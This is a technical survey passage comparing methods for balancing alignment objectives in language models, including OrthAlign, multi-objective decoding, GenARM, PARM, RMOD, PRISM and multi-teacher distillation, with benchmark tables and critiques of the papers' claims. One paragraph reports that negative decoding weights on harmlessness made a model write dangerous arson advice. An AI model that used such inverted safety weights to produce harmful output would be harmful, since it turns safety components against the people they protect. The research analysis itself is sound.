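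The paper calls the updates "non-interfering", but its proof guarantees less than the term suggests. The proof limits how much a safety score can rise after an update, but the concern is that the score will fall. It rules out a fall mainly by assuming that the score never curves downwards. Perpendicular changes in one layer can also interact in later layers, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

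### Results and comparison with MODPO

Lin, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Mistral models for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn, using two sources of helpfulness and truthfulness data. The table shows results for Llama-3 trained on one of these sources, UltraFeedback. RSDPO trains on pairs chosen from the model's own answers, and KnOTS merges adapters.

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness | Average |
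|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Soup of DPO specialists | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 60.2 |
| MODPO | 56.5 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
| KnOTS | 82.3 | 63.7 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| RSDPO | 80.6 | 71.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

OrthAlign had the highest average in all four combinations of model and data, beating the best competitor by 3.0 to 5.8 points. That lead is useful but much smaller than the 13.96% improvement in the abstract. OrthAlign beat MODPO by 8.5 to 10.6 points on average, mostly because of harmlessness, where it led by 17 to 31 points. On helpfulness, it ranged from slightly worse than MODPO to 5.5 points better.

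A more direct comparison is to add the projection to MODPO. With two objectives on Llama-3, this raised MODPO's share of harmless answers from 48.5% to 79.3% and its helpfulness win rate from 68.0% to 71.0%. Adding it to ordinary DPO raised the harmless share from 71.2% to 93.8% and the helpfulness win rate from 60.2% to 65.7%. Since the losses stayed the same, these gains are good evidence that the projection helps.

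These results are weaker evidence against MODPO. It scored 48.5%, less than two points above the starting model, even though harmlessness had half the weight, so this may not have been a well-tuned version. Lin, Xu and colleagues also tested MODPO only with equal weights, although it is designed to cover a range of trade-offs. OrthAlign produces one model and gives users no weighting to adjust.

OrthAlign still leaves some interference, as changing the training order shows. Training on harmlessness alone made 90.4% of answers harmless, and this fell to 88.1% after OrthAlign trained the model on helpfulness. In the opposite order, helpfulness started at 77.2% and fell to 61.9% after harmlessness training. The averages were similar, but the method protected harmlessness much better than helpfulness. One possible reason is that a model can refuse a request without using the directions that helpfulness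 training changed, and a refusal is unhelpful even if the model has kept its other skills.

OrthAlign is also less modular than the other two methods. Each update depends on the ones before it, so a developer who replaces the first objective also has to repeat the later training.

### Tests of general ability

Of the three methods, only Preference Vector has been tested directly for an alignment tax, and the test was small. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and found that the model kept its ability to answer them when the preference vectors were added at moderate strength.

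HoE's tests cover Chinese, mathematics and code, all skills its specialists were trained for. They show how much of a trained skill remains after compression and merging, but not whether adding a harmlessness adapter damages skills that no specialist was trained for. OrthAlign's experiments include TruthfulQA, but truthfulness was one of its training objectives. None of the three papers reports calibration, which Hu and colleagues found could get much worse while accuracy barely changed.

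## Multi-objective decoding: combining predictions as the text is written

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) avoids the side effects of combining parameters by combining the specialists' predictions instead. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. At each token, a formula combines the specialists' probabilities according to the weight given to each objective, so changing the weights requires no training.

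### Deriving the formula

Suppose each specialist $\pi_i$ is the best possible model for its own reward $r_i$, and all the specialists share a reference model and a penalty coefficient $\beta$. By the closed-form optimum, $\pi_i$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$, and the best model for the weighted reward is

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\right)$$

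The weights sum to one, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals the product of the terms $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{w_i}$. Splitting it up in this way gives

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]^{w_i} \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

The rewards and the reference model no longer appear in the formula. A developer who has the specialist models can calculate the combined probability of a response by multiplying the specialists' probabilities for it, each raised to that specialist's weight, and dividing by the sum of these products over all responses.

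This works only because of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers, which score (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) on two objectives. Without a penalty, one specialist would always give the first answer and the other the second. The third answer is best for equal weights, but we couldn't tell from the specialists' predictions whether it is better than the fourth. With the penalty, each specialist keeps some probability on every answer the reference model might give, and we can infer the rewards from those probabilities.

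### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible responses and two specialists with equal weights. Response B is a compromise.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Product before normalising | 0.187 | 0.250 | 0.187 |
| Product rule | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Plain average | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

For A, the product is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.05} = 0.187$. B scores highest because both specialists give it a moderate probability, while A and C each get only 5% from one of them. Averaging the probabilities has the same effect as choosing a specialist by coin flip, so it favours the two extremes.

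With a weight of 0.8 on the first specialist, the product rule gives about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.11.

### From whole responses to single tokens

No one can list every possible response, so MOD applies the formula to the next token and picks the token with the highest combined score. This only approximates the exact rule, which normalises once over all complete responses. MOD normalises at every token, so it does not account for conflicts that come later in the text.

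For example, suppose both specialists begin half their responses with "Yes" and half with "No". After "Yes", they agree completely on how to continue. After "No", there are two possible continuations. One specialist gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the product for each continuation is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, so the products after "No" sum to 0.6, while those after "Yes" sum to 1. The exact rule therefore begins $1/(1 + 0.6) = 62.5\%$ of responses with "Yes". Sampling token by token would begin only 50% with "Yes", because both specialists give that first token a probability of 50%.

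Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance. Always taking the highest-scoring token can also miss the highest-scoring response.

Real specialists also fall short of the optimum. The paper proves that the resulting loss is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in a specialist's log-probability for a whole response and $C$ limits how far the specialists diverge from the reference model. The guarantee is weak for long texts because errors accumulate. An error of 0.01 per token in the same direction adds up to 2 over 200 tokens.

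Lee and colleagues object that MOD produces intermediate trade-offs with a formula and never trains a model on them. In the ideal case this doesn't matter, because the formula gives exactly the model that such training would aim for. But when the specialists are imperfect, no later training corrects the combined model's mistakes.

### The cost of running several specialists

MOD with three specialists of equal size takes about three times as much computation per token as a soup. It also takes three times the memory, unless the specialists are adapters that share a base model. Developers can run the specialists in parallel to limit the delay, but that doesn't reduce the computation. In a heavily used system, the extra computation for generating text could therefore exceed what was saved on training.

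The specialists need a common vocabulary but, unlike those in a soup, they can differ in size and architecture.

### Results and comparison with weight averaging

Shi and colleagues tested MOD on specialists trained from seven-billion-parameter models, using off-the-shelf reward models to score the outputs. On Reddit summaries, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs between objectives than both rewarded soups and MORLHF. On the assistant task, it beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives but did worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than a rewarded soup. On safety data, it generally beat rewarded soups and did slightly worse than MODPO.

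The paper also gives theoretical reasons for MOD's advantage over soups. If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights is equivalent to MOD. When deeper layers differ, the best model for a given weighting of the objectives may not be any average of the specialists. In an extreme case, reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the altered model with the original cancels those matrices out. This example shows that averaging can fail, but it doesn't show how often, since specialists fine-tuned from the same model are unlikely to differ so drastically.

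Another experiment combined three models from the Tülu 2 family: a 7B model trained for code, a 13B model trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a 13B model trained on general feedback. The table lists their weights in that order.

| Model | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialist, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
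| Helpful and harmless specialist, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General feedback specialist, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| MOD (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| MOD (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

All three combinations reasoned better than any of the specialists, which is encouraging for general ability. But the improvements of 7.9% to 33.3% claimed in the abstract are for the last combination compared with the code specialist alone. In mathematics, that combination scored 5.5 points below the best specialist. With nearly equal weights, the combined model was worse at code than all three specialists. The combined system runs 33 billion parameters for every token. The experiment didn't test the models before alignment, so it can't show how large the alignment tax was.

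MOD also works with negative weights, as long as the weights sum to one. Weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −11.96, and weights of 5 and −4 lowered it to −14.88. With the latter weights, a soup only repeated the word "Start", while MOD wrote fluent, dangerous advice about setting fire to a house. As with preference vectors, a user who can set negative weights can use a safety component to make the output less safe.

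### GenARM: small reward models guiding a frozen model

MOD still needs a full specialist model for each objective, which takes a lot of compute when the base model is large. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) trains only small reward models and uses them to guide a frozen base model.

An ordinary reward model scores finished answers, but guiding a model requires a score for each possible next token. Scoring unfinished answers is inaccurate, and finishing an answer for every candidate token is slow. GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward is the log-probability it gives the response:

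$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Training uses the usual comparisons and loss, and the model learns how to divide the score among the tokens. In theory, this form doesn't restrict which preferences the reward can express. Subtracting $\log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from any reward turns it into a log-probability, and because that amount is the same for every answer to a prompt, the preferences between answers don't change.

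With one reward model per objective, the next token follows

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \pi_{r,i}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i/\beta}$$

This is another product of predictions, but the base model always keeps its full influence.

GPT-4 compared GenARM's responses with a DPO model's on 300 assistant prompts. GenARM won 48.0% of the comparisons and lost 45.1%, so the two were about equally good. GenARM clearly beat earlier methods of guiding a frozen model. It took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 130.5 seconds for Transfer-Q, which scores candidate tokens by partly completing the answer after each one.

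GenARM is most useful when the base model is too large to train. On a general instruction-following test, a 7B reward model guiding a 70B model recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training gave the 70B model. In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and a comparable one to MORLHF.

### PARM: one reward model for every weighting

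GenARM trains a separate reward model for each objective and has to run all of them. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the objective weights $\mathbf{w}$ as an input. Its adapter has the form $B\,W(\mathbf{w})\,A$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices like those in LoRA and $W(\mathbf{w})$ is a small square matrix. Part of $W$ is the same for all weights, and a linear layer computes the rest from $\mathbf{w}$. Training minimises the weighted sum of the losses on all the objectives, with new random weights at each step.

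Lin and colleagues compared the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. The weighted reward in the table is the weighted sum of the two scores, averaged over eleven weightings. MOD used 7B specialist models to guide the 65B model.

| Method | Hypervolume, 7B base | Weighted reward, 7B base | Hypervolume, 65B base | Weighted reward, 65B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | not tested | not tested |
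| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 121.7 | 3.46 |

MOD again beat the soups in an experiment by a different team. GenARM had a larger hypervolume than MOD but a much lower weighted reward, so it reached good trade-offs but didn't reliably give users the one they requested. Scaling may explain part of this. In their own experiment, Xu and colleagues used exponents of up to 5 for harmlessness and at most 1 for helpfulness. Lin and colleagues used weights that summed to one and set $\beta$ to 1, so the exponent for harmlessness had a much smaller range.

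With three objectives and 1.1B reward models guiding a 7B model, PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM and 42.9 for MOD. The costs were also lower:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Time to write 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MOD, with small specialists | 4.59 million | 59.0 seconds |
| GenARM | 4.59 million | 48.4 seconds |
| PARM | 1.53 million | 39.0 seconds |

The paper describes PARM as $k$ times faster than GenARM for $k$ objectives. In this test, with three objectives, PARM was only about 1.24 times faster because both methods also have to run the 7B base model.

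PARM is somewhat less modular than GenARM in exchange for these gains. Adding an objective to GenARM means training one more reward model, while adding one to PARM means retraining it on all the objectives. Retraining PARM still takes much less compute than retraining a 65B model.

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) extends this sharing. All the objectives use the same internal features, and the weighting only scales and shifts them. On the safety task, UniARM improved hypervolume by 18.5% and weighted reward by 30.2% over PARM, without adding parameters or slowing generation. When a small reward model guided a larger base model, the gains were 9.1% and 6.8%.

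### RMOD: protecting the weakest objective

All these methods need someone to supply a weighting. Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, chooses the weights itself, to protect whichever objective is doing worst. It needs a value function for each objective, a model that predicts the final reward from unfinished text. RMOD then writes the response in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens:

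1. The frozen base model writes 16 candidates for the next block.
2. The value functions score each candidate on every objective.
3. An optimiser finds the weights that make the best achievable result as low as possible.
4. RMOD keeps the candidate with the highest score under those weights.

Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely under the base model, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (9, 2) and (5, 5). With equal weights, the first candidate wins by 5.5 to 5. The worst-case weights shift towards harmlessness, where the first candidate scores only 2, so the second wins.

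Formally, RMOD solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \lambda \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $V_i$ is the expected value on objective $i$. The problem is linear in the weights and concave in $\pi$, so swapping the maximum and minimum doesn't change the answer. The closed-form optimum then solves the part for $\pi$, leaving a convex problem with one variable per objective. A large $\lambda$ concentrates the weights on the worst objective, while a small one keeps them nearly equal.

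To test this, Son and colleagues compared each answer's lowest score with that of the base model's answer. With GPT-4o as judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with equal weights won 57.6%. With about a thousand prompts, that difference could easily be chance. With reward models as judges, RMOD led other methods by up to 20%. Both RMOD and the equal-weight version got worse as the number of objectives increased to ten.

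Finding the weights adds less than 5% to the time, but generating and scoring 16 candidates is slow. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 0.32 for the base model alone. Son and colleagues therefore trained a single model to imitate RMOD's answers. It won 57.9% of the GPT-4o comparisons and ran as fast as the base model.

### PRISM: training the specialists to work together

MOD's specialists never meet until someone uses them. PRISM, a method that Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trains them together. (It has no connection with the PRISM dataset of users' preferences.) It has one positive policy $\pi_i^+$ for each reward and a shared negative policy $\pi^-$, which learns to give answers that fail on at least one objective. The combined model divides by the negative policy, which makes such answers less likely:

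$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\prod_i \pi_i^+(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}}{\pi^-(y \mid x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i - \gamma = 1$$

The derivation is the same as MOD's, with an extra penalty for failing any objective. In one test, the positive weights were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, and $\gamma$ was 0.05.

All the policies share one language model, and each has its own learned prefix, a short set of trainable vectors added to the prompt. For $n$ rewards, the model processes $n+1$ copies of the text in a single batch. Generating each token therefore takes about as long as one forward pass, but the computation grows with $n+1$. During training, the combined policy generates the answers that all the individual policies learn from.

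Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with methods that combine the rewards before each update, including GDPO, which puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them. On science questions, with rewards for correct answers and for following the required format, PRISM had the highest overall score on all three models. Much of its largest lead came from following the format more often. On GPQA, a 1.5B DeepSeek model followed the format 81.3% of the time with PRISM and at most 27.7% with the other methods. Its accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM, compared with at most 30.8% with the others.

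The reported lead of 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B seems to be a mistake. The GPQA average in that row is 58.45, but the three scores used to calculate it average 47.62. With the corrected average, the lead is 2.6 points. The lead on Qwen2.5-3B is only 0.6 points.

Separate policies also seem to matter less than the paper's title suggests. On a tool-use test, replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered scores by 0.9 to 1.8 points. Every reward still updates the same underlying model, so updates can still conflict, and adding a reward requires more training. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) later used an adapted version of PRISM as a baseline for its own method, which mixes adapters. Changing the weights had less effect on the adapted PRISM's scores than on those of the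 new method.

The paper says that PRISM reduces a "multi-reward alignment tax", because the model's accuracy with tools hardly changed when the researchers added rewards for format and length. That result concerns a trade-off between objectives, whereas the GPQA results are closer to a test of the alignment tax itself. Qwen2.5-3B answered 33.9% of the questions correctly before training, 31.9% after PRISM and 29.9% after GDPO, even though both methods rewarded correct answers. The two smaller models became slightly more accurate with PRISM. These differences are only a few points on a few hundred questions, so they are weak evidence that PRISM preserves ability better than GDPO.

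## Distilling separately trained specialists into one model

Multi-objective decoding runs every specialist for each token, whereas distillation uses the specialists only during training, as teachers for a single student model. In 2026 several developers of large models adopted *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD), in which the specialists correct text that the student has written. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with MOPD.

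Most of the specialists are trained for skills such as coding, mathematics or using software tools. Only a few are trained for safety, honesty or following instructions, so the results are better evidence about combining abilities than about balancing conflicting objectives.

### How the student learns

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash:

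1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain. The specialists and the student all start from this model.
2. Train one copy per domain with reinforcement learning, using whatever reward suits the domain, such as correct answers in mathematics or passing tests in software.
3. Freeze the specialists. Give the student a batch of prompts from all the domains and let it write its own answers.
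4. Send each answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain. The specialist writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
5. Move the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, then go back to step 3.

During distillation, the student gets a correction at every token, which helps it learn where a long solution went wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer.

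### The reverse-KL loss

The student minimises its average divergence from the specialist along its own answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the length of the student's answer in tokens, and $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the matching specialist give to token $v$ at position $t$. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models, so it weights each token by the specialist's probability.

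The choice between them matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose there are three possible next tokens and two imperfect students:

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Focused student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| Spread-out student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Reverse KL is lower for the focused student. The spread-out student often writes C, which the teacher almost never does, and that token alone adds $0.3 \times \log(0.3/0.01) = 1.02$ to its loss. Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, because the focused one has almost dropped B. Reverse KL therefore pushes an imperfect student towards the teacher's most likely continuations. This suits a task where one good method is enough, but the student may lose other methods that were just as good.

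The implementation that needs the least compute uses only the token the student wrote, with $\log q_t - \log p_t$ as the reward. If the spread-out student writes A, the reward is 0.41, and if it writes C, the reward is −3.4. This method fits easily into existing reinforcement learning code but gives a noisy signal. Other versions compare the two models on the teacher's most likely tokens or on the whole vocabulary.

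The loss is the same divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty, with the specialist in place of the reference model. If a specialist were the exact optimum for its own reward and penalty, matching it would be equivalent to maximising that reward under the same penalty. In its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage makes a similar argument for leaving rewards out of distillation. Each specialist's reward is already implicit in its probabilities, so the student needs only one answer per prompt instead of a group to compare. In exchange, Upstage deliberately accepted a lower chance that the student would outperform its teachers.

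### Why not merge the specialists or copy their answers?

Developers wanted to avoid what the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, attributes this effect both to merging and to fine-tuning on one domain after another. It says merging can disrupt the parameter structures each specialist relies on.

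Developers could also have the specialists write answers and fine-tune the student on those transcripts. But the student then trains only on the specialists' text, while in use it has to continue its own. A specialist's solution rarely contains the mistakes the student would make, so the student gets little practice at recovering from them. This problem, known as exposure bias, is worse in long tasks, where one unusual step can lead to a situation that appears in none of the transcripts.

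Ma and colleagues compared these options on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept, averaged over the three domains, with two further benchmarks included.

| Method | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Instructions (IFBench) | Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
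| Specialist in each domain | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88.2% |
| One domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuning on transcripts | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82.4% |
| Averaging the specialists | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 32.8% |
| Adding their weight changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 85.7% |
| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 93.7% |

The see-saw is clear when the model is trained on one domain after another. The model kept 98% of its improvement in following instructions, which it learned first, but only 57% of its improvement in mathematics, which it learned second. Its performance in mathematics fell during the later training on software.

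MOPD did best overall, but its lead over joint training is smaller than it looks in the last column. Its average lead was 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in following instructions and 1.6 in software, where 1.6 points is eight of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Merging did much better when the researchers added the specialists' weight changes together than when they averaged the specialists' weights.

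Ma and colleagues then report results for the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, and fell short by 2.2 points on IFBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues didn't train a joint model of that size for comparison.

### What other developers report

Upstage trained twelve specialists for Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters:

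- **Reasoning:** mathematics, science and engineering, and code.
- **Agents and tools:** coding agents, general tool use, search, and office work in one or several workspaces.
- **Preference and alignment:** following instructions, human preference, safety, and abstention, which means declining to answer.

Kuaishou used five specialists for KAT-Coder-V2.5, covering software engineering, general tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. It found that distillation became unstable on long tasks. As the student's text gets longer, it can drift away from what the teacher saw in training, which makes the teacher's probabilities unreliable. Letting the student write its own text therefore moves some of the mismatch to the teacher.

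Kuaishou dealt with this in two ways. It first fine-tuned the student on the specialists' transcripts, so MOPD supplemented this kind of training. It then compared the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens at each position, and gave the correction less weight where the two lists had little in common. After enough poor matches in a row, the student stopped learning from the rest of the answer.

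DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra added an earlier version of the student as a teacher for areas that no specialist covered.

These reports show that MOPD works for very large models, but they are weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. The Solar and KAT-Coder reports compare the finished models with other companies' models, but not with the specialists they were distilled from or with jointly trained versions.

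### Starting the student from a merge

Merging and distillation can also be combined. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one model that handles images and text, one each for science and mathematics, documents, computer screens, physical space, and general questions about images. They randomly dropped some of each specialist's weight changes, scaled up the rest, and merged the specialists in equal shares. They then used the merged model as the student for distillation.

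| Student's starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Supervised training on pooled data | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Document specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Merge with equal shares | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with tuned shares | 68.5 | 69.8 |

A model that matched the best specialist in every domain would score 70.9. Before any distillation, merging the specialists in equal shares produced a model that scored 1.8 points higher than supervised training on pooled data. The base model needed 200 updates of distillation to catch up with the merged model. Searching for better shares raised the starting score but made no difference after 50 updates.

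This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate training, because every specialist had a reinforcement learning stage and the pooled model did not. Two specialists also began from models trained on several domains, and the document specialist began from the pooled model. That specialist scored higher than the equal merge before distillation. So the merge benefited from pooled training as well as from specialisation.

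Chang and colleagues repeated the test with four specialists trained only on their own domains. After 50 updates, the model initialized by merging was again ahead of both the base model and the strongest single specialist. This is better evidence that merging gives a good starting point, but it doesn't show how pooled training with a reinforcement learning stage would have performed.

Distillation helped most on the benchmarks where merging had lost the most. On We-Math, a set of visual mathematics problems, the merged model scored 12.6 points below the specialist, and distillation recovered 7.6 of those points. Training the merged student on the specialists' fixed answers instead of its own lowered the average by 1.2 points, to 68.6. That difference is modest, but it is larger than the 0.4 points lost by replacing reverse KL with forward KL.

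### When the specialists have drifted apart

Chang and colleagues' specialists were close enough to merge well. Specialists drift further apart when they are trained for longer or by more different methods, and plain distillation can then fail badly. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from a four-billion-parameter model. The medical, legal and tool-use specialists learned from examples, and the finance and instruction-following ones learned by reinforcement learning. Ordinary MOPD almost matched the finance specialist. On tool use, it raised the score from 5.3% to only 7.9%, while the specialist scored 66.7%.

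Their remedy, iterative merging, alternates distillation with small merges:

1. Start from an equal merge of the specialists.
2. After every 25 updates, test each domain on held-out questions.
3. For each domain that has kept no more than 60% of its specialist's improvement, add 0.3 times that specialist's weight change to the student.
4. Continue distilling.

The main run added the tool-use change at a strength of 0.2 at the start and 0.3 three more times later, for a total of 1.1. The finance change stayed at 0.2. Iterative merging kept 86.9% of the specialists' improvement, compared with 53.8% when MOPD started from the equal merge and 42.8% when it started from the original model. Adding the same total changes all at once kept 79.0% when done at the start of distillation and 23.3% when done at the end, so the student needs further training after a merge.

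More than half of the gain over the equal merge comes from tool use, which the team tested with one attempt at each of 114 tasks. The method still raised the medical, legal and instruction-following scores by three to four points each.

To find out why merging helps, Kim and colleagues had a student write the beginning of an answer and its specialist teacher finish it. The specialist did better when a merged student wrote the beginning than when a student fine-tuned on transcripts did, even when the merged student scored no higher by itself. A merged student seems to write text that its teachers can continue well, so its benchmark score is a poor guide to how much it will learn.

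*P²-MOPD* (2026) learns the merging shares during distillation. With a four-billion-parameter student, the worst domain kept 89.4% of its specialist's improvement, compared with 84.1% for iterative merging and 47.2% for ordinary distillation from a merge. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 88.0%, 48.7% and 32.0%.

Liang, Qu and colleagues worked with six specialists that had drifted a long way from a 35-billion-parameter student. Ordinary MOPD kept 30.0% of the specialists' average improvement, less than the best merge, which kept 42.3%. It even made the student worse at business tasks that need several rounds of tool use. Iterative merging kept 79.8%. Their own recipe kept 97.0% by combining several measures:

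- It starts from an equal merge of the specialists and the original student.
- It trains on prompts where the specialist does better than the original student, and later repeats those that the student still fails.
- It gives each specialist equal weight in the loss, however long the answers are.
- It adds a frozen copy of the merged model as another teacher, which keeps the student close to its starting point.
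- It finishes with ten updates aimed at any skill that is still far behind.

The team then changed one part at a time. These figures are from before the final ten updates:

| Version | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Complete recipe | 91.3% |
| Random prompts | 77.4% |
| Only the token the student wrote | 72.6% |
| Start from the original student | 71.4% |
| No frozen copy as a teacher | 60.8% |
| Equal weight for every token | 60.7% |
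| Forward KL instead of reverse KL | 44.6% |

The percentages exaggerate the differences. The specialists averaged only 3.6 points more than the student, so a one-point change on the benchmarks changes the percentage by 28 points. Four of the six skills were also measured only on private benchmarks. But the direction of the differences is plausible, and the choice of loss seems to matter far more here than it did for Chang and colleagues, whose merged student began close to its teachers.

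Weighting every token equally did so much damage because answers differ in length. *Open-MOPD* (2026) identified this problem in a controlled experiment where every prompt went to the right specialist. A domain's influence on training still depended on how many tokens the student wrote rather than how many prompts the domain supplied. In Liang and colleagues' data, answers averaged 1,100 tokens for perception and 5,500 for general reasoning, so with equal numbers of prompts, reasoning would have five times the influence of perception.

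Correcting the imbalance doesn't always help. With the drifted specialists, the corrections from *Open-MOPD* raised the share of retained improvement from 30.0% to 69.2%. But when Chang and colleagues applied the same corrections to a student that began from a good merge, the average score fell from 69.0 to 68.5.

The choice of loss may also explain part of the failure on tool use. The loss in Kim and colleagues' version of MOPD used only the token that the student wrote. When Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss covering the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, ordinary MOPD scored 52.6% on tool use instead of 7.9%.

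The two teams also calculate the share of improvement kept differently. Kim and colleagues average the percentages for each domain, while Liang and colleagues compare average scores, which gives more weight to domains with large gains. On the same five domains, Liang and colleagues report 97.5% for their recipe and 94.1% for iterative merging. Applying Kim and colleagues' method to Liang and colleagues' scores gives about 91% and 86%.

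### Losses outside the trained domains

None of these comparisons tests for an alignment tax, because they measure only the skills the specialists were meant to teach. The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), which also tested the student on other benchmarks. The student had 1.7 billion parameters, and the teachers had 1.7 or 8 billion. The table shows results for agent tasks.

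| Training method | Teacher size | Improvement kept | Loss on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1.7 billion | 96–98% | 5.4 points |
| MOPD | 1.7 billion | 96–98% | 2.1 points |
| Transcripts | 8 billion | 99.3% | 14.8 points |
| MOPD | 8 billion | 73.3% | 3.3 points |

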